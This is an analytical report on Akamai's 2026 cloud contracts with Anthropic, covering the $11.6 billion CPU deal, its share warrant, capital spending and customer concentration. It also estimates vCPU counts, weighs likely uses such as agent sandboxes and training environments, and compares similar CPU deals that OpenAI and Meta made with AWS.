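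In February 2026, Akamai disclosed a contract that was clearly for AI. A large US technology company agreed to pay $200 million over four years for a cluster of several thousand NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, along with other cloud services. In March, Akamai published the technical details and described the cluster as one of the largest of its type (Akamai, 2026).

On 7 May 2026, Akamai announced a seven-year contract worth $1.8 billion with a "leading frontier model provider". The next day, Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, citing unnamed people. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Inks $1.8 Billion Computing Deal With Akamai* (2026) reports that both companies declined to comment. Later reports support the identification. Kelly describes the September contract as an expansion, and its terms refer to a "Project Plan 3", which suggests that the two companies had earlier plans.

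Neither company appears to have disclosed the hardware in the May contract. It could be GPUs, as in the February contract, or CPUs, as in the September one, or both. The $1.8 billion is therefore a poor measure of Anthropic's demand for CPUs.

Akamai expected the May contract to bring in $20 to $25 million in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web. The $1.8 billion contract averages about $64 million a quarter over seven years, so Akamai expected revenue to start at roughly a third of that rate.

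In August, Akamai's chief executive, Tom Leighton, announced another contract, worth $600 million over four years, with a US technology company. StockStory's *Akamai’s Q2 Earnings Call* (2026) describes it only as a contract for cloud infrastructure.

| Disclosed | Customer | Value | Length | Average per year | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Large technology company | Over $100 million | Several years | – | Ordinary cloud services |
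| February 2026 | Large US technology company | $200 million | 4 years | $50 million | Mainly GPUs |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, according to Bloomberg | $1.8 billion | 7 years | $257 million | Undisclosed |
| August 2026 | US technology company | $600 million | 4 years | $150 million | Undisclosed |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | $11.6 billion | 7 years | $1.66 billion | For CPU workloads |

The three contracts from February to August 2026 add up to $2.6 billion. Riley gives a total of more than $2.8 billion for that period, so Akamai must also have signed some smaller ones. With the September contract, the total for the year is more than $14 billion.

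### The September contract

Anthropic's commitment to buy about $11.6 billion of cloud capacity and related services is subject to delivery and service availability, according to Akamai's filing with the US securities regulator, as reported in Nordqvist's *Akamai's 11.6 billion dollar Anthropic deal ties cloud revenue* (2026). Novaknown's *Anthropic Can Build 5% Akamai Stake Through Cloud Spending* (2026) explains that Anthropic can also end a project plan after a serious outage, under specified conditions. The agreement covering all the plans has its own termination rights for serious breaches that the party at fault doesn't fix.

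Akamai expects to begin service in late 2027 and expand it through 2028, until revenue reaches about $1.7 billion a year. The seven-year term probably starts when service begins rather than at signing, so Anthropic would be paying until about 2034 or 2035. If the term had started in September 2026, fewer than six years would remain after the first delivery, and even six full years at $1.7 billion would bring in only $10.2 billion.

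The contract can grow by up to $9 billion, in three steps of $3 billion each, to a total that Akamai rounds to $20 billion. Each step is "subject to mutually agreed terms", according to Telecompaper's *Akamai signs USD 11.6 bln cloud contract with Anthropic*. Anthropic doesn't have to buy more, and Akamai can apparently refuse a price it dislikes. Some reports call the $9 billion an option, but it is weaker than one, because an option normally lets the buyer purchase at terms fixed in advance.

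Akamai's finance chief, Ed McGowan, told analysts that by November the company had contracted for all the data center space and power it needs for the $11.6 billion commitment. It had also secured about 70% of the servers' hardware, memory and other components. Prices for the rest could still rise, but Lincoln reports that the contract has a price adjustment to protect Akamai's margins if they do. Anthropic therefore seems to bear at least part of the risk of rising memory prices.

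### The warrant

Akamai also gave Anthropic a warrant, a right to buy Akamai shares at a fixed price within a set period. Leighton told Bloomberg that this was "a serious step" but would help "bring the companies together", according to Novaknown. Akamai had never included a warrant in a cloud contract before.

It works as follows:

1. The warrant covers 387,051 preferred shares, each initially convertible into 20 common shares. That makes 7,741,020 common shares, or about 5% of Akamai.
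2. When Anthropic makes its first payment under Project Plan 3, 40% of the warrant vests, meaning that Anthropic may use that part. It is worth about 2% of the company's shares.
3. Each further $3 billion that Anthropic commits during the warrant's seven-year term vests another 20%, or about 1% of the company's shares.
4. To use the warrant, Anthropic pays $111.33 per common share, or $2,226.60 per preferred share. The full warrant would cost 7,741,020 × $111.33, or about $862 million.
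5. The preferred shares carry no votes while Anthropic holds them, but they earn the same dividends as the common shares they represent. If Anthropic sells them to an outsider, they turn into ordinary voting shares.

Some reports say that the first 2% vests with the $11.6 billion commitment, but Novaknown, which gives the fullest account of the filing, shows that signing isn't enough for it to vest. If Anthropic pays nothing until service begins, the first 2% won't vest until late 2027.

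The warrant is only worth using if Akamai's share price is above $111.33. Its value on a given day, if Anthropic could use it at once, is

number of shares × (share price − $111.33)

The last column below uses the price of $149.05 that Reuters reported for 8 May 2026, the day after Akamai announced the earlier contract. Akamai issued the warrant more than four months later, so the column is an illustration and doesn't give the warrant's value in September.

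| Part of the warrant | What Anthropic has to do | Common shares | Cost | Value at $149.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 40% | Make the first payment | 3,096,408 | $345 million | $117 million |
| Next 20% | Commit $3 billion more | 1,548,204 | $172 million | $58 million |
| Next 20% | Commit another $3 billion | 1,548,204 | $172 million | $58 million |
| Last 20% | Commit another $3 billion | 1,548,204 | $172 million | $58 million |
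| Whole warrant | | 7,741,020 | $862 million | $292 million |

Each $10 increase in Akamai's share price adds about $31 million to the value of the warrant's first part and $77 million to the value of the whole warrant. The warrant is worth more than these amounts because Anthropic can wait years to see whether the price rises and loses nothing if it falls.

For Anthropic, the warrant works like a discount. At $149.05 a share, the first part is worth about 1% of the $11.6 billion commitment, and each later part is worth about 2% of the $3 billion it requires. Akamai offers nearly twice as many shares per dollar for an expansion as for the original contract. But unless Akamai's share price rises a lot, 2% is too little to make Anthropic order billions of dollars of capacity it doesn't need.

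If Anthropic exercised the warrant, Akamai's other shareholders would own a smaller part of the company. They would lose roughly the value in the last column, since Akamai would receive $862 million for shares worth $1.15 billion.

Novaknown compares the warrant to other AI deals in which suppliers and customers have a financial interest in each other. Investors worry about such deals because a supplier can create its own sales by giving a customer the money to buy its products. That worry applies less here because Akamai isn't giving Anthropic any cash, and the first part of the warrant is worth very little compared with what Anthropic has to pay. A milder form of the problem remains, because news of a large order from Anthropic can raise Akamai's share price and therefore the value of Anthropic's warrant.

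### Spending before revenue

Akamai expects to need about $5.5 billion of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as servers and networking equipment) to serve the $11.6 billion commitment. This capital expenditure equals 47% of the committed revenue, and Akamai has to spend much of the $5.5 billion before Anthropic pays for any service.

Because components are scarce, Akamai raised its planned capital expenditure for 2026 by about $1.7 billion to buy memory and other critical parts in advance. Novaknown separately lists an authorization for Jabil, a contract manufacturer, to buy roughly $1.7 billion of memory, which Akamai has to pay for on receipt. The two amounts are so similar that they may largely cover the same purchases. If Akamai doesn't use the memory, it could have to pay to store or dispose of it.

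Akamai has published expected margins for all the contracts it signed in 2026. Once these are running at full rate, it expects an adjusted EBITDA margin of about 75%. EBITDA is profit before interest, taxes and depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment losing value. A margin of 75% leaves 25% of revenue for running costs such as data center rent, power and staff. The September contract makes up most of the total, so the same margin gives a rough idea of its profit:

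| Over seven years | Amount |
|---|---|
| Committed revenue | $11.6 billion |
| Running costs, at 25% of revenue | $2.9 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $5.5 billion |
| Profit before interest and tax | $3.2 billion |

The profit is 28% of revenue, close to the operating margin of about 30% Akamai forecasts for these contracts. Akamai therefore seems to expect the contract to pay for nearly all of the equipment, so it can make a profit without finding a second customer for the servers after seven years.

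Akamai's return, however, depends heavily on when the payments arrive. The internal rate of return is the yearly interest rate at which the later income would exactly repay the spending, and Akamai expects about 13% after tax. In a simplified case, Akamai spends the whole $5.5 billion on one day and receives the $8.7 billion left after running costs in seven equal yearly payments. Its return before tax is then 13% if the first payment comes after one year, and 10% if it comes after two. Since Akamai's expected 13% is after tax, its actual schedule must be more favorable than either of these, probably because it will buy equipment in stages as the service grows.

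The $5.5 billion in spending is large for a company of Akamai's size. Akamai's adjusted EBITDA was $416 million in the second quarter of 2026, and at that rate it would take more than three years to total $5.5 billion. Akamai forecast capital expenditure of $2.4 to $2.6 billion for the fourth quarter, more than twice its expected revenue for that quarter, and about $3.5 to $3.7 billion for all of 2026, or around 80% of revenue.

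McGowan said that Akamai would pay for its expansion through 2028 mostly with its existing cash and the cash its business produces, possibly with some outside financing. Akamai also has convertible notes, which are debt that investors can exchange for shares, coming due in 2027. If deliveries to Anthropic were late, Akamai might have to repay or refinance this debt before it received any revenue from the contract.

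### Dependence on one customer

Akamai expects the contracts it signed in 2026 to bring in about $2.2 billion a year once they reach their full rate at the end of 2028. If Bloomberg identified the May customer correctly, Anthropic would provide nearly $2 billion of this, or about 90%. Akamai forecasts total revenue of more than $7 billion for 2028, so one customer could soon account for over a quarter of its sales. The Next Web pointed out this risk in May, when the commitment was less than a sixth the size of the September one.

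Akamai's alternative was to rely on its delivery and other cloud application business, where revenue fell 6% in the second quarter, partly because customers were renewing their contracts at lower prices. A seven-year commitment provides much more predictable revenue and gives Akamai a reason to build data center capacity on a scale that its existing cloud customers could not have justified.

Anthropic seems to have negotiated good terms. McGowan said many of the other large contracts Akamai is discussing would have significantly higher returns, because those customers want less capacity or shorter commitments. The September contract therefore raises Akamai's total profit more than it improves the return on each dollar invested.

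If Anthropic left early, Akamai could rent the servers to someone else, since ordinary CPUs suit many kinds of customers. But Akamai's cloud infrastructure business was bringing in revenue at an annual rate of only about $440 million in the third quarter. To replace $1.7 billion a year, Akamai would have to find almost four times that amount in new business, probably at a time when Anthropic and other AI companies needed fewer CPUs and prices were falling.

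Better software for sharing cores is mostly a risk for Anthropic during the seven years, because Anthropic has committed to spend a fixed amount. The risk to Akamai comes later, because if AI companies learn to run many more agents on each core, Anthropic may not want the extra $9 billion of capacity and may not renew the contract. Akamai's revenue outlook for 2028 already assumes that Anthropic orders nothing beyond the $11.6 billion. Its forecasts also leave out any other contracts worth several billion dollars.

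### The share price and the November results

Investors welcomed both contracts with Anthropic. On 8 May, Akamai's shares rose about 28%, to $149.05. Akamai had roughly 150 million shares, so the rise added about $5 billion to its value, almost three times the total revenue of the contract it had just announced. Akamai published its first-quarter results at the same time, but these were unremarkable, so investors probably expected more contracts to follow.

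After the September announcement, Akamai's shares rose by more than 20% in evening trading. KSL's *Akamai signs $11.6 billion cloud deal with Anthropic* reported a gain of 22%. Shortly before the market opened the next morning, the gain was 15%, according to Moadel's *Akamai Surges 15% on $11.6B Anthropic Cloud Deal* (2026). The percentage gain was smaller than in May, although the new contract was more than six times as large. Investors may have expected some of it already, and it came with heavy spending and a warrant.

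On 5 November, Akamai reported third-quarter revenue of $1.122 billion, up 6% from a year earlier. Cloud infrastructure revenue rose 34% to $109 million. Growth was slower than in the first two quarters because the large contracts had barely started to contribute. Two of the first three contracts were bringing in revenue, and Akamai expected the third to start later in the fourth quarter.

Akamai's net profit fell to $117.1 million, or $0.77 a share, according to dpa-AFX's *Akamai Technologies Inc Profit Drops In Q3* (2026). A year earlier, it was $140 million, or $0.97 a share.

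| Third quarter | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net profit | $140 million | $117 million | −16% |
| Adjusted net profit | $269 million | $262 million | −3% |
| Costs left out of the adjusted figure | $129 million | $145 million | +12% |

The adjusted figure leaves out some costs that Akamai doesn't consider part of its regular business. These costs caused about $16 million of the $23 million drop in profit, so the regular business did only slightly worse than a year earlier. *Akamai Technologies (NASDAQ:AKAM) Announces Earnings Results* (Wallace, 2026) reports adjusted earnings of $1.77 a share, above analysts' average forecast of $1.67.

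The September contract can't have caused much of the fall, since Akamai signed it in the last two weeks of the quarter. But it will add to the pressure on margins, because Akamai has to pay for data centers before it earns anything from them. McGowan expects the adjusted operating margin, which was 25% in the third quarter, to fall by about one percentage point and reach its lowest level in the first half of 2027. Accounting rules for leases could lower it by another one or two points next year without affecting cash.

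Akamai forecast adjusted earnings of $1.50 to $1.70 a share for the fourth quarter, and the midpoint was slightly below the $1.63 that analysts had expected, according to Kearing (2026), in *Akamai Technologies (NASDAQ:AKAM) Announces Q4 2026 Earnings Guidance*. The midpoint of its full-year revenue forecast was about $37 million lower than in August, mostly because problems with supplies and outside data centers delayed two contracts and moved about $30 million of revenue into 2027. McGowan said that Akamai had solved these problems and would not lose the revenue or pay penalties.

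The $30 million is small, but delays in 2027 could cost Akamai much more. The company expects cloud infrastructure revenue of $1.1 to $1.3 billion that year, with only 25 to 30% of it in the first half. At the midpoints of those ranges, revenue would average about $435 million a quarter in the second half, four times the figure for the third quarter of 2026. Leighton said the forecast allows for some further delays.

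## Why Anthropic ordered CPUs, and why from Akamai

Akamai publicly attributes the September contract to rapid growth in Anthropic's CPU workloads, but hasn't said what those workloads are. In the statement Kelly quotes, Leighton mentions Akamai's "expanding global footprint" and its experience with large companies, but no particular use for the processors. According to Lincoln, Akamai's executives discussed the contract's power, components and margins in some detail on the November earnings call and described the work only as CPU workloads.

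Anthropic declined to comment on the May contract. It filed a Form S-1, which describes its finances and risks, for its planned public offering. The commitments that news reports quote from the filing are totals for all computing, so they don't show how much of the money is for CPUs.

Others have assumed that the CPUs are for agents. Jacob Bourne, an analyst at Emarketer, linked the deal to "increasingly compute-intensive agentic workloads" in a Reuters report carried by KSL, but he was commenting on AI infrastructure in general. The product menu on Akamai's website, which includes an "Akamai Agent Sandbox", is a slightly better clue. Akamai therefore sells the kind of environment agents need, although Anthropic may want only the servers and run its own sandbox software on them.

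### Anthropic's other computing contracts

The Akamai contract is a small part of Anthropic's computing plans. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that a 10 November amendment to the S-1 lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Akamai's $11.6 billion is 1.3% of that.

Press reports based on an earlier version of the filing gave lower figures. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) appeared in October. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) counted $321.4 billion in leases that Anthropic had signed by the end of June but that had not yet started. The two amounts add up to $888 billion, so the $567 billion probably leaves out those leases.

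Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for almost a third of the November total. Anthropic must pay them at least $276.2 billion in total, due only as they deliver the capacity but whether or not Anthropic uses it, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The agreement with Amazon is for up to 5 gigawatts, based on Amazon's Trainium AI chips, according to ICT Business' *Anthropic Signs $1.8 Billion Computing Deal with Akamai*. Anthropic also uses SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, which has more than 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs, according to The Next Web's *Akamai’s stock had its best day in 22 years*. Riley and KSL report Anthropic's contracts with TeraWulf and Nscale, which own data center campuses.

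| Supplier | Size | What Anthropic gets |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Cloud capacity, including TPUs |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Cloud capacity, including Trainium chips |
| Nscale | $45 billion | AI cloud capacity in West Virginia |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Cloud capacity |
| TeraWulf | About $19 billion over 20 years | 401 megawatts at a data center campus in Kentucky |
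| Akamai (September) | $11.6 billion over 7 years | Capacity for CPU workloads |
| SpaceX | Over 300 megawatts | Over 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs |
| AMD | Up to 2 gigawatts | GPUs, in racks that also contain CPUs |

Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its obligations by the end of 2030. If that covers everything from October 2026 on, it averages about $106 billion a year, and Akamai's $1.7 billion a year is 1.6% of that.

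CPUs may make up more than 1.6% of Anthropic's computing, because the GPU racks contain CPUs too and Anthropic can rent ordinary servers from Google, Amazon and Microsoft under its existing commitments. AMD's forecasts imply that by 2030 AI companies will spend about 12% as much on CPUs as on AI accelerators. If Anthropic's spending came anywhere near that proportion, Akamai would supply only a fraction of its CPUs.

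### How many vCPUs the money buys

Neither company has disclosed the number of processors, but the price of the contract allows two rough estimates.

The simplest method is to divide Anthropic's payments by the rental price of a vCPU. At full rate, $1.7 billion a year is about $194,000 an hour. Chung and colleagues put the price of a vCPU at $0.03 to $0.06 an hour, so this would rent 3.2 to 6.5 million vCPUs. The two sandbox prices quoted earlier from *Arctic-SWE*, which include 4 GB of memory per vCPU, work out to $0.05 and $0.09 an hour. At those prices, the same money would rent 2.2 to 3.9 million.

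These numbers look too low given the $5.5 billion Akamai expects to spend on equipment. Even with 6.5 million vCPUs, Akamai would spend about $850 on each. A server with two of AMD's largest Venice chips has 1,024 threads, so at one thread per vCPU it would cost about $870,000. That is hard to believe for a server without GPUs, even when memory is scarce.

The other method starts from the cost of the equipment. If a vCPU costs Akamai $200 to $500, including its share of the memory, storage and network, the $5.5 billion would buy 11 to 28 million vCPUs. That price range is an assumption, because server prices in deals of this size are private. It works out to roughly $200,000 to $500,000 for each Venice server.

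| Method | Assumed price | vCPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox rental | $0.05–0.09 an hour | 2.2–3.9 million |
| Ordinary cloud rental | $0.03–0.06 an hour | 3.2–6.5 million |
| Cost of equipment | $200–500 each | 11–28 million |

The results differ mainly because Anthropic is probably paying much less than the published rental prices. Hourly customers can leave at any time, so the provider must also charge them for the hours when nobody is renting the server. Anthropic has committed to pay for seven years. The equipment estimate implies a price of only 0.7 to 1.8 cents per vCPU-hour.

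The equipment estimate could also be too high. Anthropic may have ordered servers with a lot of memory or fast storage, which would raise the cost per vCPU, and the contract includes "related services" as well as computing capacity.

Ten million vCPUs is a reasonable middle estimate, but the true number could easily be half or double that. Ten million vCPUs would take about 19,500 of the largest Venice chips, or 136 of AMD's CPU-only Helion racks.

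### Sandboxes for Claude's users

Claude Code usually runs its tools on the programmer's computer, but Anthropic also offers a hosted version that runs them in the cloud. Developers who build products on Claude can use a code execution tool, which runs programs in a container that Anthropic hosts. According to Anthropic's documentation in early 2026, each container had one CPU and 5 GB of memory, and cost $0.05 an hour after a free allowance.

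Hosted sandboxes fit the contract fairly well because they can run far from the GPUs. The number of sessions also grows with the number of customers, so Anthropic can expect to need the capacity for years, even if it can't predict exactly how much.

The amount of capacity is harder to explain. If each session reserved 2 vCPUs, 10 million vCPUs would support 5 million sessions at once. If Anthropic shared cores until memory ran out, as in the earlier example with 0.8 GB per session and 4 GB per vCPU, the same capacity would support 50 million sessions. That many sessions would mean a large part of the world's programmers were using hosted sessions at once.

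Anthropic could still need this much if it doesn't share cores heavily, if each customer runs many agents at once, or if the agents do more demanding work than today's typical coding session. Not sharing cores heavily would be the most expensive of these, because Anthropic would be paying for millions of vCPUs that sit idle most of the time. However, Anthropic has legitimate reasons to leave some slack. In a February 2026 post on coding evaluations, it reported that scores on one benchmark differed by 6 percentage points between its tightest and loosest resource limits.

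Demand for this use peaks daily, which is a drawback under a fixed commitment. A company that rents servers by the hour can give them back at night, but Anthropic will pay Akamai the same amount at all hours. The commitment is therefore good value only if Anthropic uses it for demand that lasts all day, or has other work to run in quiet hours.

### Training environments

Training can provide that other work, because many rollouts can wait until customers are asleep. Coding rollouts can also run far from the GPUs, as hosted coding sessions can.

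Training alone probably can't account for the whole order. Yan and colleagues put the cost of Amazon's sandboxes at 1.7 to 4.0% of the cost of the GPUs. At those ratios, $1.7 billion a year of sandboxes would serve $43 to $100 billion a year of GPUs doing reinforcement learning. That is between 40% and nearly all of Anthropic's obligations, which average about $106 billion a year and also have to cover answering customers, other kinds of training, and buildings.

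The comparison with DeepSeek supports the same conclusion. One unit of DeepSeek's system has about 30,000 cores. At two vCPUs per core, ten million vCPUs are five million cores, or more than 160 of these units.

These ratios could rise, though. Models are getting better at long tasks, and training on such tasks keeps each sandbox open longer. Developers may also move toward tasks that need heavier software than a typical bug fix, such as simulations or scientific analysis, which keep CPUs much busier. By late 2027, when Akamai expects to start service, the average rollout may differ considerably from Amazon's.

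One feature of the contract is no help for training. Akamai advertises a network close to users, and a training environment has no users.

### Web search and ordinary service software

Claude can also search the web and read pages, but this probably needs little CPU on Anthropic's side, as with the web-search agent that Choi and colleagues tested.

There is no sign in Akamai's announcement or its November call that Anthropic plans to build its own index of the web, but it would need far more CPUs if it did. An index is large, has to stay in memory or on fast disks, and serves queries all day, so a seven-year contract would suit one.

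Ordinary service software fits Akamai's traditional business better than the other candidates, but the contract's size makes it unlikely to be the main reason. All of Akamai's customers for delivery and other cloud applications paid $391 million in the third quarter, according to Lincoln, or about $1.6 billion a year. Anthropic alone would pay slightly more than that. A service that mainly sends text to its users doesn't need as much delivery capacity as all of those companies combined, many of which send video.

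The most likely explanation is that Anthropic uses the CPUs as a shared pool, running customers' sandboxes when demand is high and training or evaluation when it is low. It could also run ordinary service software on some of the same servers. This would fit both the size of the order and the fixed payments, but it is a guess based on what other companies do.

### Scarcity and financing

Anthropic could have gone to a larger cloud company, and it already has contracts with the three largest. The shortage of server CPUs is one possible reason it chose Akamai. In May, Leighton said that Akamai could secure both CPUs and GPUs despite higher prices, according to Best AI Tools, citing Reuters.

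But Akamai didn't have the servers either. It is building nearly all of the capacity for this contract and won't deliver any until late 2027, so the contract won't relieve a shortage in 2026. Akamai could offer a plan to obtain the servers and a willingness to reserve them for one customer. A larger cloud company with the same access to components would have had to weigh Anthropic's order against those of thousands of other customers.

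Anthropic could also have bought the servers itself. Forlini reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centers. But it spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and the equipment for the Akamai contract will cost more than 11 times as much. Global Data Center Hub points out that Anthropic's computing capacity is mostly on other companies' balance sheets, and that Anthropic's promise to pay lets those companies finance it.

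By the earlier rough calculation, Akamai earns $3.2 billion from this arrangement over seven years, before interest and tax. If Anthropic owned the servers and could run them as cheaply as Akamai does, it would save that amount, minus the cost of raising $5.5 billion. It would also have to hire people and find data center space. Anthropic is trying to grow as fast as it can, so $3.2 billion over seven years may be a reasonable price for having Akamai do this instead.

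Akamai's space and power may be especially useful because they leave more electricity for GPUs at Anthropic's main sites. The TeraWulf lease, at about $2.4 million a year per megawatt, gives a rough upper limit on the amount of power involved. Akamai's running costs for the Anthropic contract should be about $425 million a year, or 25% of revenue. If all of that went on space at TeraWulf's price, it would pay for about 180 megawatts. That would support about 130,000 GPUs at Colossus 1's ratio of 220,000 GPUs to 300 megawatts. The actual amount of power is probably much lower, since running costs also include staff, network connections and, depending on the lease, electricity.

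### Price and a wider choice of suppliers

McGowan's comments on returns suggest that Anthropic got better terms than Akamai expects to give many other customers. It is not known whether Akamai was cheaper than Amazon or Google, because nobody has published what those two companies offered. The warrant probably had little effect on the price, since it amounts to a discount of only about 1%.

The length of the contract may have helped the two companies reach a deal. Global Data Center Hub reports that some of Anthropic's power agreements run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, so the leases run for about five years. Anthropic has therefore committed to Akamai's CPUs for longer than it usually commits to AI chips. A longer term makes it easier for Akamai to recover its $5.5 billion, and Anthropic takes less risk with CPUs than with GPUs because a seven-year-old CPU can still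 run a sandbox.

Using another supplier also makes Anthropic a little less dependent on the largest cloud companies. Google sells AI models that compete with Claude. Some of the companies Anthropic pays for computing are also among its shareholders and lenders, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Akamai doesn't compete with Anthropic in frontier models, and the warrant could make Anthropic a shareholder in Akamai.

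The contract only slightly reduces Anthropic's overall dependence on Google, Amazon and Microsoft, since $11.6 billion is only 4% of what it owes them. The effect may be much larger for CPUs alone. If Anthropic can run its sandboxes on Akamai's servers, a shortage or outage at another cloud is less likely to stop its agents, and Anthropic can negotiate its next contract from a stronger position.

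These commitments require Anthropic to keep growing. Zinner reports that it spent 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $9 billion. A year earlier, it had spent about twice its revenue. The share fell because revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity Anthropic had ordered in advance. Anthropic would still have to pay these fixed costs if growth slowed, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that its customers can leave at any time. In the 12 months from October 2026, $70.7 billion falls due, about four times the yearly rate of spending in the first half. Misjudging its need for CPUs would hurt Anthropic much less than misjudging its need for GPUs by a similar proportion.

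### Nearness to users

Akamai's preferred selling point is its proximity to users. In May, Leighton told CNBC that Akamai had infrastructure in 700 cities and 130 countries, so agents and AI apps "can run right near their users", according to Claw Times. The same article argues that small delays add up over an agent's many steps. Akamai's *Fast, Intelligent and Secure at the Edge* cites a finding that 56% of organizations see latency, the delay before a response, as the main barrier to using AI at scale.

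This argument is weak for most agents. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so moving a server 5,000 kilometers closer saves about 50 milliseconds on each round trip. The coding tasks that Zheng and colleagues ran with Claude Haiku took 5.8 minutes on average, so a programmer wouldn't notice a 50-millisecond difference.

Nearly all of an agent's round trips are between the sandbox and the model. The user sends one request and reads one answer, but in the applications that Chang and colleagues tested, an average request led to about 25 tool calls. If Anthropic moved the sandbox 5,000 kilometers closer to the user and the same distance further from the GPUs, it would save 50 milliseconds once but add 50 milliseconds to each tool call, so the task would take about 1.2 seconds longer. That is less than 1% of 5.8 minutes, so the location hardly matters, but if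 delays do add up, they are a reason to put sandboxes near the model.

Some uses benefit from a nearby server. People typing into a remote terminal or watching an agent operate a desktop notice delays on every keystroke or screen update, and people talking to a voice assistant notice delays in its replies. Some customers also need their data to stay in a particular country, which is easier for a provider with data centers in many countries to arrange. These needs may justify a small part of the contract.

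Akamai will probably put most of the servers in a limited number of large data centers, which also suggests that being near users isn't the main reason for the deal. Riley describes a distributed network with thousands of locations, but if Akamai divided $5.5 billion equally among the 4,300 locations that Leighton mentioned in May, each would get less than $1.3 million of equipment, or a handful of large servers. Akamai had to contract for new data center space and power, which it would hardly need for a few servers per site.

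Large sites are better for sandboxes because bursts of work even out across more servers and Anthropic would need to store sandbox images in fewer places.

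## CPU capacity at other cloud companies

OpenAI and Meta announced agreements for large numbers of CPUs before Anthropic did. Both agreements are with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have committed to quite different things.

| Date | Customer and supplier | Size | Hardware | Stated use of the CPUs | Commitment to CPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | OpenAI, AWS | $38 billion over 7 years | NVIDIA GPUs, with room to add CPUs | Agents | None announced |
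| April 2026 | Meta, AWS | Price undisclosed, at least 3 years | Tens of millions of Graviton cores | Agents and other work | Yes, and Meta can expand it |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, Akamai | $11.6 billion over 7 years | Undisclosed CPUs | "CPU workload demands" | Yes, and the companies can agree to expand it |

### OpenAI and Amazon, November 2025

OpenAI's contract is mainly for hundreds of thousands of GPUs. OpenAI (2025) also announced "the ability to expand to tens of millions of CPUs" for agents. This allows for expansion but is not an order, and OpenAI gave no separate price for the CPUs.

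The number almost certainly refers to vCPUs or cores, because ten million server chips at $2,000 each would cost $20 billion, or about three-quarters of the server CPU market in 2025 by AMD's figures. Renting ten million vCPUs at $0.03 an hour, the low end of the prices quoted earlier, would cost $2.6 billion a year, almost half of the contract's yearly average of $5.4 billion. OpenAI would probably need a larger contract or a big discount to use the full allowance.

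OpenAI has since signed a larger contract. In his 2026 letter to shareholders, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned a recent OpenAI commitment of over $100 billion but gave no figure for CPUs. The November announcement is therefore weak evidence of how many CPUs OpenAI needs, but it shows that the two companies were planning for agents' CPU use more than ten months before Akamai's announcement.

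### Meta and Amazon, April 2026

Meta made a firmer commitment. It will start with tens of millions of cores of Graviton, Amazon's Arm-based CPU. Quartz (2026) mistakenly reports this as tens of millions of processors. The newest Graviton, Graviton5, has 192 cores per chip, so 20 million cores would take about 104,000 chips. Quartz also cites a CNBC report that the agreement lasts at least three years.

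Meta (2026) attributes the deal to "the CPU-intensive workloads behind agentic AI". Amazon lists real-time reasoning, code generation, search, and coordinating multi-step tasks. Search and coordination are among the tasks CPUs handle for agents. The model does most of the reasoning and code writing, although CPUs run the code afterwards. Amazon also mentions "various workloads at Meta", so some of the cores may run ordinary software.

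Meta's order may be larger than Anthropic's. The middle estimate for the Akamai contract was ten million vCPUs, or about five million cores at two vCPUs per core. Twenty million Graviton cores would be four times as many. AWS counts each Graviton core as one vCPU, so they would cost Meta about $3.3 billion a year at the 1.9 cents per vCPU-hour that the middle estimate implies for Anthropic. That is consistent with Quartz's description of a multibillion-dollar agreement, but both the number of cores and the price are guesses.

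Meta has its own data centers and is a lead customer for AMD's Venice, so it could have installed more CPUs itself. TechRadar stresses that Meta is buying the surrounding infrastructure as well as the chips. Meta's stated reason for the purchase is that no single chip design suits every kind of work. It may also want to keep space and power at its own sites for GPUs, but its announcement doesn't mention this.

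Jassy wrote in his letter that two large AWS customers asked to buy all of the Graviton capacity available in 2026, and that Amazon refused because other customers needed it. This is some of the best evidence of a CPU shortage at a large cloud company, because it concerns CPUs specifically. But the requests may partly reflect the over-ordering described earlier.

Graviton's later sales figures are less clear. Amazon's *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year*, a results release from before the third quarter, reported that revenue commitments for Graviton had almost tripled in one quarter. One contract the size of Meta's could account for much of that increase. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reported that third-quarter commitments for Graviton and Trainium together were more than 20 times as high as a year earlier. Trainium is Amazon's AI chip, so the combined figure is weak evidence of demand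 for CPUs.

Amazon signed further AWS agreements with both Meta and OpenAI before its third-quarter results, but Amazon (2026) listed them without their terms.

### Third-quarter results, supply and prices

In the third quarter of 2026, AWS revenue rose 39% to $46.0 billion. Microsoft Azure's revenue rose 48% to $33.2 billion, according to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*. Google Cloud's sales grew 103%, and its chief executive emphasized demand for TPUs, according to a headline linked in Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*. These figures combine CPUs, AI chips, storage and software, so they don't isolate growth from CPUs.

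Millward reports that Jassy did connect AI to other computing on Amazon's earnings call, arguing that customers run inference near their data and then buy more computing, storage and networking for reinforcement learning and agent tools. That matches the uses of CPUs described earlier. But his explanation is not neutral evidence, because he also had to justify about $220 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, and AWS's growth is a large part of his case.

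The growth of AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, gives some support to Jassy's argument. Tens of thousands of customers use it, and in the third quarter they deployed twice as many agents as in the previous three quarters combined. But a deployed agent may handle millions of sessions or none, so the number of agents doesn't measure how many CPU cores they use.

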